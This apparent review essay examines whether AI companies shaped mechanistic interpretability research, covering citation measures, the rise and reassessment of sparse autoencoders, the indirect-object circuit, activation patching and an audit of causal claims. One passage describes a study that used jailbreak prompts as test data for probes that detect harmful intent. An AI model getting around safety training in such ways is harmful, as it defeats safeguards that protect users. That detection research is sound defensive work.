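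Another measure, *betweenness centrality*, shows how often a paper lies on the shortest route between two others in the graph. For a paper *v* it is

Σ σₛₜ(*v*) / σₛₜ

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes between papers *s* and *t*, σₛₜ(*v*) is the number that pass through *v*, and the sum covers all such pairs. A high score suggests that a paper links different parts of the literature. The typical interpretability paper scored higher than the typical paper in any other track except large language models.

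The survey ran from March to June 2024 and drew 138 responses, 61% of them from people who did not work on interpretability. Of the 138 respondents, 133 called interpretability research important. Among those outside the area, 60% said it gave them ideas. Most respondents thought NLP would still have progressed over the previous five years without it, but more slowly. People who worked on interpretability or read a lot of it were more sceptical about its effect than other respondents.

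The survey's respondents were probably more sympathetic than NLP researchers in general, since the team advertised it partly through its own networks. PhD students made up 41%, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who didn't do research.

Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 papers from outside interpretability that, according to Semantic Scholar, had drawn heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third proposed a new method. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. The team concluded that interpretability had substantially influenced NLP, especially research into reasoning and bias, but had not driven the most influential models and methods.

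These results cover interpretability within NLP and can't be carried over to mechanistic interpretability. The study's definition includes any work that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems, even if the researchers only test a model's answers. The study also leaves out papers first published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS unless they cited, or were cited by, an ACL or EMNLP paper. Its starting papers end in 2023, before most of the growth in mechanistic interpretability. Of the 140 mechanistic interpretability papers that Khanbayov and Kurban counted from 2023 to 2025, 127 appeared in 2024 and 2025.

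### What do the databases miss?

Many important works in this field are forum posts and company web pages, which Web of Science does not cover. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed influential work on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Anthropic's site, though their survey respondents named some of these posts as influences. The team's list of influential metaphors also includes the "residual stream", a term for a transformer's shared running total that Elhage and colleagues popularised in a 2021 writeup.

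Missing records make companies look less influential than they are. Suppose, as another invented example, that 25 of the 100 references in a set of university papers go to company web pages. If a database omits 20 of them, it will show 5 company references out of 80, and the companies' apparent share will fall from 25% to about 6%.

A database can also list a work without its references. Semantic Scholar supplied reference data for only 21,633 of the 32,559 papers in Muntakim and colleagues' collection, even though these were ordinary conference papers, which are easier for software to read than web pages.

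*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows what can go wrong with citation and publication data. The paper accompanied Anthropic's 6 July 2026 announcement, *A global workspace in language models*. The researchers argue that language models keep a small set of internal representations that they can report and reason with, and they borrow the term "global workspace" from neuroscience. Their main tool refines the logit lens, which comes from a LessWrong post, and they build on earlier writeups by Anthropic colleagues, including Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen.

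In a plain-text copy of the web page, most of the citations turn into blank spaces. A database that relied on such a copy would miss the citations to both the neuroscientists and the company's own earlier work. Even a perfect copy of the bibliography would include a forum post and several lab writeups that might have no records of their own. The paper illustrates the mix of sources a lab may draw on, but a single paper can't show whom companies usually cite.

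Lost references affect the argument about credit. If a database has no reference list for a company's writeup, an analyst may wrongly conclude that its authors ignored academic work. If the analyst excludes these writeups, the citation graph will contain only the company papers that also went to arXiv or a conference, and their authors may have cited more academic work to satisfy reviewers.

Databases may also count the same result more than once, since it can appear as a forum post, an arXiv preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper, sometimes under different titles. Geiger and colleagues, for instance, retitled their paper on the theory of causal abstraction after releasing it. Mosbach and colleagues had to search for some renamed papers by hand, even though they started from official conference lists. If a database treats three versions of a paper as three works, it inflates the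 number of publications and splits the citations among them. If it adds up the citations to all three, it may count a later paper twice if that paper cited two versions.

### How could researchers measure company influence?

A proper study would have to build its own list of works. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) offers a starting point, as it extended an existing collection of AI safety papers with work from 35 labs, including Redwood Research and EleutherAI, and from individual researchers. For mechanistic interpretability, the list should also cover Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the main forums, BlackboxNLP, the dedicated workshops and the large machine learning conferences. Whoever runs the study would merge all versions of a work into one record with its earliest date, then check a random sample of reference lists by hand.

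Researchers would need to fix two definitions of the field before looking at any citations. One would select works by method, in line with the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic interpretability", and the other by community, as Saphra and Wiegreffe do. People could reasonably disagree about which community some authors belong to, so several coders should classify the same authors independently and report how often they agree. A finding that appeared under only one definition would be much weaker than one that appeared under both.

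The study should also record where each author worked at the time, allowing for people with two employers, such as Geiger at Stanford and Goodfire. It should put former company employees in a separate category, because a paper that Nanda wrote independently after leaving Anthropic isn't quite company research or evidence of outside interest.

The study would mainly compare company and university works on the same topic, published in the same months and on models of similar size. If university researchers cited the company works much more often, companies would at least be getting more attention. The study should then separate passing citations from cases where researchers used a company's method, software or model. Semantic Scholar's automatic labels could help, but someone would have to check them.

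Co-authorship would provide a second measure. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses it rather than citations, on the grounds that citations are noisy and an imperfect sign of how people received an idea. That study excluded everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people, or 22% of the total. The same rule would be a mistake here because it would remove many students and newcomers, whom company research may have drawn into the field.

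Neither measure shows that a company changed what anyone did. A popular writeup may simply have appeared just as researchers were turning to its subject. To test this, the study could compare the number of university papers on a topic before and after a major company release with the number on similar topics that had no such release. The estimated effect is

(after − before) on the company's topic − (after − before) on the comparison topics

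Suppose papers on the company's topic rise from 10 to 40 a year, while those on comparison topics rise from 10 to 25. The estimate is 30 − 15 = 15 extra papers a year. This estimate holds only if the topics would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Companies may choose topics that are already becoming popular, so the researchers should check that the topics had grown at similar rates for several years before the release.

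Sparse autoencoders would be an obvious but difficult case to study, because a rise in work on them after 2023 could be due to either Anthropic or Sharkey's group. The researchers could check which group later authors cited for the method and ask those authors where they got the idea. They should also include company releases that attracted little interest, because studying only famous ones would almost certainly make companies appear very influential.

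## Did companies set the research agenda?

Companies set part of the agenda. Anthropic drew attention to the problem that sparse autoencoders address, and its reports helped make these autoencoders the field's most fashionable method in 2024. Companies did not lead the field to language models, which university researchers were already interpreting.

A company sets a research agenda only if outsiders choose a topic or method because of what the company did. Publishing a lot or being widely cited isn't enough. If a company did set the agenda, outside work should have moved towards its choice after a delay, and further than general trends in AI can explain. The claim fails if outsiders made the choice first, or if they and the company were reacting to the same event. Dates can therefore rule out the claim but not prove it. Outsiders' own accounts of what they were building on are better evidence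 for it.

### Industry ties in other research

Companies have a large presence in AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more than others, tend to cite one another and rely more on recent work. It also cites earlier estimates that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to these companies, and that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry.

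These figures make company influence plausible, but they don't show that companies changed what anyone chose to study. A company can also form ties to a topic by hiring or funding people who already work on it.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) compared industry ties across topics. About 49% of the research had such ties, so if companies had no preference among topics, roughly half the papers on each should have had them. Roughly half did for mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. Ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation, and far less common in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, which is more likely to reveal harm done by the companies.

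Someone could run the same comparison for interpretability by checking whether papers on sparse autoencoders have more company ties than papers on grammar in language models. They would need a rule for classifying teams with both company and university researchers, which are common. A high share of papers with company ties would also not show whether companies had drawn people to the topic or hired people already studying it.

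### The move to language models

NLP researchers took up language models before Anthropic did. They had been publishing on the models' inner workings since 2016 and had held their own workshop since 2018. The Circuits thread studied image models until April 2021, and Anthropic published its first paper on transformers that December. If the company had set the agenda, academics should have turned to language models only from 2022 onwards.

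The success of language models better explains the change of subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many researchers changed fields as excitement grew over dialogue systems and models such as GPT-3, and describe the Circuits group's move as part of this migration. Companies built many of those models, so in a loose sense they did change what everyone studied, but they would have done so even if they had never employed an interpretability researcher.

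The case for company influence is stronger for methods, since some NLP researchers adopted the Olah group's approach of tracing how components work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2024 paper by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita as an example of NLP research inspired by the circuits framework. Voita was already studying attention heads in 2019, before Anthropic existed, so the company can't have given her the subject, but it probably influenced her method.

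Newcomers who learned from forums are harder to classify. People such as Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic, taught them to look for circuits. But many had entered the field because they feared what language models might become. They would probably have studied language models anyway, perhaps with probes or by testing the models' answers.

### Where did sparse autoencoders come from?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the problem on 14 September 2022. All but one of the authors' names belong to a team centred on Anthropic; the exception is Martin Wattenberg of Harvard. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features *x* into fewer numbers and then rebuild it:

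*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Here *W* compresses the list, its transpose *W*ᵀ expands it, *b* is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one example, the network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and discarded the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it stored extra features at overlapping angles. This caused little error because overlapping features interfere only when they are active together.

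This showed that training can produce superposition, though only in toy networks. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. They suggested three ways to deal with superposition: train models without it, use sparse coding to recover the features from an ordinary model, or combine the two.

People outside Anthropic soon took up the second option. By the end of 2022, Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, then at the startup Conjecture, had tried a sparse autoencoder on artificial activations built from 512 known directions in a 256-dimensional space. The autoencoder recovered the directions, but it struggled on a real language model. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a forum post, described a repeat of the artificial experiment and released the code for it, because Conjecture's code was proprietary. Trenton Bricken of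 Anthropic had also repeated the experiment.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was working on all three options. It gave up on models without superposition partly because neurons in such models still turned out to have mixed meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each determines a different next token.

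If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss, the penalty for poor predictions, is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to both.

Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey's group "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning" (another name for sparse coding), and especially on the sparse autoencoder. Anthropic had been exploring the same approach in parallel, but only as one of several. Conjecture's early focus on the method is evidence against Anthropic's leadership, but not against the influence of companies in general, because Conjecture was also a company.

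### Two papers in the autumn of 2023

The first full paper on the method in this line of work came from outside the large companies. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, published their results in September, weeks before Anthropic's report. They listed affiliations with EleutherAI, MATS, Apollo Research and the Bristol AI Safety Centre. They trained sparse autoencoders mainly on two small public models, with about 70 million and 410 million weights, and combined contributions from many places:

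| Ingredient | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Superposition as the problem to solve | Anthropic's 2022 work |
| Sparse autoencoder as the solution | Sharkey's group at Conjecture |
| Language models to study | EleutherAI's Pythia family |
| Automatic scoring of features | OpenAI |
| Activation patching | NLP researchers |
| Sentence task used as a test | Redwood Research |

To score a feature, researchers had a language model read passages that activated the feature and describe what they had in common. The model then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other passages, and the score was the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. By this measure, the features were far easier to interpret than neurons, random directions or the results of two standard statistical methods, at least in the early layers. The advantage shrank in later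 layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's answers. They used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran a second sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob, and then moved selected features in the first run to their values from the second:

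*x*′ = *x* + Σⱼ (*c*′ⱼ − *c*ⱼ)*f*ⱼ

In this formula, *x* is the original activation, *f*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, and *c*ⱼ and *c*′ⱼ are its strengths in the two runs. If a feature has strength 0.5 in the first run and 2 in the second, the patch adds 1.5 times its direction. Patching these features brought the model's predictions closer to those for the Vanessa sentence than patching the same number of directions found by a standard statistical method.

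Bricken and colleagues published Anthropic's report on 4 October 2023. They studied a transformer with only one layer and 512 MLP neurons, but trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations, far more than most outsiders could have processed. The resulting dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team examined one with 4,096 features in detail.

They also repeated the procedure on a second transformer, trained from a different random start, to see whether the same features would appear. They matched each feature with the most similar one in the other model. The median correlation between the matched features' activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This made it less likely that the features were accidents of one training run, although both models had the same design and training data.

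Cunningham's group published before Anthropic's report appeared, so outsiders did not simply copy a method that Anthropic had introduced. But Anthropic had brought the problem to the group's attention. The group wrote that it was building on Sharkey's work, which was a response to Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*.

### Why did the method become so popular?

In 2024, Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, EleutherAI released a set for Llama 3 8B, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection for its open Gemma 2 models. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post by two researchers who tested the method, called it the "hot topic" of mechanistic interpretability over the previous year and a half.

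Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Anthropic's 2023 report with inspiring this wave and list 11 pieces of follow-up work, five of which came from Anthropic itself, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They meant the list to illustrate the trend, and it is not a representative sample.

Google DeepMind is the clearest case of this kind. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired the format, and named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. The team then improved the method. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed a side effect of the usual penalty on large coefficients. Suppose the correct coefficient is 2, and the training loss is the squared error plus the coefficient itself:

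(2 − *x*)² + *x*

This is smallest at *x* = 1.5, so the autoencoder underestimates how active the feature is. They changed the design to reduce such errors.

In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to a transformer without setting off a boom like the later one. Anthropic's prestige might explain much of the difference, though the two cases also differ in other ways. According to Bricken and colleagues, Yun's group looked for fewer directions than the activations had dimensions, so they were not trying to undo superposition. By late 2023, many more people were also interested in language models, and OpenAI's scoring method had made it practical to label thousands of features automatically.

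The success of language models partly explains the boom, since it supplied both the models to study and the software that labelled the features. It can't explain why so many people preferred sparse autoencoders to probes or causal abstraction, which work on the same models. Sparse autoencoders were attractive because researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, and Anthropic's readership probably helped too. No available evidence shows how much of the enthusiasm came from the method and how much from Anthropic's readership, and the two papers came out too close together for their dates to help separate the two.

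### The reassessment

Some criticism of sparse autoencoders started outside the companies, which suggests that outsiders were not simply taking their lead from them. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at small research programmes and universities, showed that a feature can fail to respond where it should because a narrower feature has absorbed part of its meaning. A feature for mathematics, for instance, might not respond to some passages about algebra. In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that common quality scores for sparse autoencoders were broadly similar whether the transformer was trained or randomly initialized.

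Other critics had ties to companies. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler ways of detecting information in activations. The autoencoders did not consistently do better, even under difficult conditions chosen to give them a chance. Max Tegmark of MIT co-wrote the paper with Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind, and the two lead authors did the work in Nanda's MATS group. Counting this as a university paper would overlook the company's part in it.

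Google DeepMind then published its own negative results in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect users' harmful intentions from the activations of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different datasets with unfamiliar *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. They expected a probe restricted to a few autoencoder features to do well on the test examples, because it would be less able to pick up irrelevant patterns.

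An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model had no single concept of it.

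The company's team reduced its work on improving sparse autoencoders, partly because of outside research, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. Besides their own experiment, Smith and colleagues cited the absorption problem, the comparison by Kantamneni's group, and negative results from others who had tried to use the method to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour.

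Some outsiders kept working on sparse autoencoders after Google DeepMind dropped them. In September 2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* proposed another way to assess the method. In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that it recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data where these were known. A few papers can't show whether the total amount of work fell, and some of these projects may have begun before Google DeepMind's announcement. Anthropic also continued to study features, so an outsider who wanted to follow the companies would have had to choose between them.

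### Work that companies did not start

Several important lines of research began outside companies. Causal abstraction, for example, grew out of theoretical work on causal models, which Saphra and Wiegreffe trace to a 2019 paper by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Geiger, Richardson and Potts brought a related approach to language models in 2020, before Anthropic existed. Company researchers can't have set the agenda for this work, though Geiger later adopted their label, "mechanistic interpretability".

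ROME, the 2022 work on locating and editing facts in language models, also had academic roots. Bau and Belinkov, who co-wrote it, had both worked on interpreting neural networks at universities before Anthropic existed. Nanda's guide later introduced newcomers to ideas from ROME.

Linguistics is another case, with influence running from universities to the newer mechanistic interpretability community. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that NLP researchers use linguistics and the mathematical theory of formal languages to analyse models much more often than that community does. Its interest in linguistics is growing, partly because academics with links to both groups have promoted the subject. In 2024, for example, Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts published CausalGym, which uses linguistic tasks to compare causal interpretability methods.

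Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, found the circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John. Their test sentences came into wide use, and Cunningham's group used them to evaluate sparse autoencoders. But this is only a partial counterexample to the claim that companies set the research agenda, because Redwood's researchers chose the task, while the idea of explaining a model through circuits came from Olah's group.

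These examples show that companies did not set the whole agenda, though they may still have changed what a large share of newcomers chose to work on.

### How could companies influence outsiders?

Companies influence the research agenda most directly by controlling access to models. Researchers outside these companies can patch activations only in models whose weights they can obtain or use through a service such as NDIF, so each release by Google or Meta affects what outsiders can study. This control didn't decide the outcome in 2023, since Cunningham's group used models from a nonprofit and Anthropic's report was about a one-layer transformer.

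Computing power mattered more as the method grew. Bricken and colleagues considered an autoencoder with 100 times as many features as a layer of 10,000 neurons. Each of its million features would need 10,000 weights to detect it and another 10,000 to rebuild the activation, for a total of about 20 billion weights. They warned that training such an autoencoder could take more computing power than training the model it was meant to explain. They saw a "silver lining", because much of the field's agenda now seemed to depend on an engineering problem that suited the leading companies.

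When a company releases its tools, its research choices can spread to people who could never have afforded to build those tools. Anyone could download Gemma Scope and start studying features the same day, while someone with a different idea had to build the software first. But free tools also help critics, who can test a method without training anything themselves.

If prestige drove the boom, outside work should have increased soon after Anthropic's reports, regardless of which models researchers used. If tools drove it, the increase should have followed the tool releases and concentrated on the models those tools covered. A dated list of papers and the models they studied could distinguish between these explanations.

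Companies may influence research through the jobs they offer. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the September 2023 paper, later co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 report *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Such moves give students a reason to work on what companies value. But the companies were hiring people who had already chosen the topic, so the moves are equally consistent with researchers influencing companies.

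The best documentary evidence concerns funding. On 29 October 2021, two months before Anthropic's first paper on transformers, Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published *Interpretability*, part of a call for grant proposals from Open Philanthropy, and stated that Olah had written that part. The call, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, offered up to $1 million over up to two years to academics, company employees and independent researchers.

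In his text, Olah asked for research that would "reverse engineer" trained networks, most likely in the style of the Circuits thread. He listed questions about language models, including how they store facts and whether they deliberately deceive users. Almost a year before *Toy Models of Superposition*, he also asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network whose neurons had several meanings into one whose neurons each had a single meaning.

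The call's conditions favoured some methods over others. Projects were supposed to discover unexpected algorithms without assuming in advance what a network computed. An ordinary probe does not fit, because it looks for a property the researcher has already named. An NLP researcher with a good probing project would have had to change it or argue for an exception, though the call was described as open to other ideas.

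So a company researcher helped to define what a major funder would pay for. That is stronger evidence of agenda-setting than any sequence of publication dates, but it doesn't show how many people changed their plans. ROME, for example, addresses the question about facts, but that doesn't show that the idea came from the call. Open Philanthropy also had its own reason for wanting such research, since it was already worried about advanced AI, and it may have chosen Olah because his programme suited its aims. The applications would be more informative, especially if they showed what the applicants had been working on before they read the call.

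## How did company origins affect what counts as evidence?

Company researchers set the early style of argument in mechanistic interpretability, and outsiders cannot check some of their results because the models are private. The field's best-documented weakness is that researchers often draw stronger causal conclusions than their experiments support. Company origins explain much less of this problem, because nonprofit and university researchers have done the same in peer-reviewed papers.

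### The early style of proof

Olah's group relied on detailed case studies, collecting several kinds of evidence about one small part of a network, as in its seven arguments about curve detectors. Anthropic's early work on language models kept this approach and added interventions, such as switching off attention heads. Before publication, the main reviewers were colleagues and any outsiders the company chose to ask.

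An explanation that passes seven different tests is more credible than one that passes only one. But the authors chose which neurons to study, and visual examples can mislead even when chosen fairly. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, found that the texts that most strongly activated a neuron could suggest different meanings depending on which dataset the researchers searched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites this study.

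Internal checking is harder to judge. Lan and colleagues write that studies by leading experts benefit from "rigorous internal verification", which the rest of the field lacks. They cite two papers as examples but don't describe the checks. Outside readers usually can't tell whether a researcher's colleagues tried hard to find flaws in a result or mainly helped present it.

### The indirect-object circuit

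Redwood Research, a nonprofit, made the best-known early attempt to set explicit standards for evidence. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". They scored the model by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Across 100,000 such sentences, the average score was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

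Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. The main steps are:

1. *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has appeared before and record the position of the first "John".
2. *S-inhibition heads* carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it stops later heads from attending to "John". The S stands for the subject.
3. *Name mover heads* therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

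Two induction heads also help to detect the repeated name, which is not the job for which researchers had first described them.

To test the circuit alone, the team had to disable every other head. Setting activations to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced each activation with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. They left the MLP layers running. The model could not do the task when they disabled all the MLP layers after the first, so the 26 heads do not fully account for the computation.

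The team then defined three criteria. *F*(*M*) is the average score of the whole model *M*, and *F*(*C*) is the score of the circuit *C* with all other heads disabled.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the two still perform alike after the same damage. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| is small.
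- **Minimality:** every head matters. For each head *v*, there is some set *K* such that removing *v* as well as *K* changes the circuit's score noticeably.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a model has two duplicate routes to the answer, and either one alone gives a score of 3. A circuit that contains only the first route also scores 3, so it is perfectly faithful. If a researcher disables the first route in both the model and the circuit, the model still scores 3 but the circuit falls to 0, which shows that the circuit is missing a route.

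GPT-2 small has something like this redundancy. When the team disabled all the name mover heads, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The team included eight of these *backup name mover heads* in the circuit.

The final circuit came within 0.46 of the model's score, which the team described as 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1%. The circuit did less well on completeness. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a search that added heads one at a time to maximize the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original score.

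The team also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some others. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it was much easier to prove incomplete. A researcher who compared the two circuits only on faithfulness would have chosen the worse explanation.

As a practical test, Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake. Because the circuit works by detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause an error. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. They conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

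They also listed checks they had skipped for lack of time, and left open how far the account applied to other models. Later researchers have asked whether such circuits apply to other versions of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an automatic search that kept 5% of the connections in GPT-2. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. If 1 means full recovery of the model's performance, as it usually does, the circuit was already poor on the sentences used to find it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the automatic method at that circuit size than against the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand.

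### How can a patch mislead?

A patch can produce the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when researchers patch one direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. Geiger, who helped write the reply to this paper, also became a coauthor of the version published at ICLR.

Suppose a researcher wants to copy information from run A into run B along a direction *v* of length 1. If *p*_A and *p*_B are the strengths of the two activations along *v*, the patched activation is

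*x*_B + (*p*_A − *p*_B)*v*

In a hypothetical layer with two dimensions, the activation is (2, 0) in run A and (0, 0) in run B. No later part of the model uses the first dimension. The second would change the answer if it were active, but it is inactive in both runs.

If the researcher patches along the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2, then *p*_A is √2 and *p*_B is 0, so the patched activation is (1, 1). The second number was 0 in both original runs and is now 1, which changes the answer. The patch has combined an irrelevant difference with a dormant route and switched that route on, but the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model stores the information along the diagonal.

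Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the indirect-object task. They searched an MLP layer for directions with a large causal effect and found one that seemed to encode the order of the two names, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributed almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues reasoned that almost any MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a direction, and they thought it implausible that the model used them all.

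They found another direction in the transformer's shared running total that encoded the same information, and it held up when they examined which components wrote to it and read from it, so they did not conclude that researchers should stop patching directions. They also offered an explanation for other researchers' finding that ROME, the method for editing facts, could succeed even in layers where the model did not appear to store the fact. An edit could do this by activating a normally dormant pathway, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

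Makelov and Georg Lange did this work at MATS with Nanda, who had by then joined Google DeepMind. The correction therefore came from inside the mechanistic interpretability community.

### What did the audit of causal claims find?

Anyone who patches a component and concludes that the model uses it is assuming, among other things, that the patch has not activated a dormant route. This unstated assumption is an *identification assumption*, a condition that must hold for the result of an intervention to support a particular causal claim. Economists routinely state such assumptions when they make causal claims, and Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to do the same.

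They distinguish these assumptions from *validation metrics* such as faithfulness. A faithfulness score of 87% measures how well a circuit reproduces an output. It does not show that the circuit includes every route or that the score captures the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu looked for papers that treated a good score as if it settled such questions:

| | Main audit | Extension |
|---|---|---|
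| Papers | 10, chosen to cover four kinds of method | 30, from a wider range of venues |
| What the coders used | Abstracts and searches of the main text | Titles, abstracts and basic publication details |
| Coders | One | Two, working independently |
| Papers with a dedicated section on identification assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Papers that used a validation metric in place of such assumptions | 5 fully, 3 partly | 19 to 26, depending on how disagreements were settled |

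Lin and Liu picked the ten papers to illustrate their argument, and they say the sample can't show how common the problem is. Six of the papers partly discussed their assumptions, but Lin and Liu judged that none included an experiment that could have proved its causal claim wrong.

The result for the 30 papers is weaker than it looks because the coders read only abstracts. An abstract doesn't list a paper's sections, so they could hardly have found a dedicated section even if one existed. They could establish only that the abstracts didn't mention one.

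The coders also often disagreed. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they agreed in 57% of cases, when chance alone would have produced agreement in about 42%. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

(0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. On the other three questions it ranged from 0.43 to 0.56.

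Two of the ten papers in the main audit were Anthropic reports on sparse autoencoders. They received the same codes as a paper on automatic circuit discovery by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, which NeurIPS reviewers had accepted. None of the three stated its assumptions explicitly, and each used a validation metric instead. The audit therefore provides no evidence that peer review fixes the problem. Six of the eight papers from outside Anthropic discussed their assumptions in part, and neither Anthropic report did, but two reports are too few to support a general comparison, especially since the auditors chose them.

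Some of Lin and Liu's details are unreliable. They say the indirect-object study patched ten heads, but the circuit has 26. They say Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2, but Anthropic had trained its own one-layer model. They also say Wang and colleagues never addressed the possibility of parallel routes, but the backup heads are one such route, and the completeness test was designed to find more.

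Even so, Lin and Liu's main argument doesn't depend on the counts. A causal conclusion always rests on assumptions, and readers can test an assumption more easily if the authors write it down. Lin and Liu ask authors to number their assumptions, test at least one and explain what would change if it were false. Kadu and colleagues did something similar when they tested whether the effects of two attention heads in GPT-2 small were independent. Lin and Liu acknowledge that a required section on assumptions could become boilerplate.

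### One network, two explanations

The field's clearest contradiction is between two peer-reviewed papers, both accepted by ICML. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda thought that small networks combine elements of a mathematical group by multiplying matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached what they called "completely different conclusions".

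Stander's team, based mainly at the nonprofit EleutherAI, studied networks that combine permutations, which are ways of shuffling a fixed number of objects. If five cards are shuffled twice, for example, a neuron might help determine whether the first card ends up in fifth place. The card ends up there only if the first shuffle moves it to the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to fifth.

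The network can check this by addition. Suppose the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first shuffle contributes the value of the place where it puts the card. The second shuffle contributes *minus* the value of the place whose card it moves to fifth. If both places are second, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron doesn't fire. If the places are second and fourth, the sum is 2 − (−2) = 4 and the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that puts the first card in fifth place. Another neuron, with the signs reversed, fires when the sum is negative. By doing this for all 25 combinations of card and place, the network can identify the complete shuffle.

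Mathematicians call a set such as "all shuffles that move the first card to fifth place" a *coset*. Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron responded to cosets, and they tested this account with causal experiments. They warned that even in such a simple setting, it was "incredibly difficult" to do this kind of research and be confident of the conclusions.

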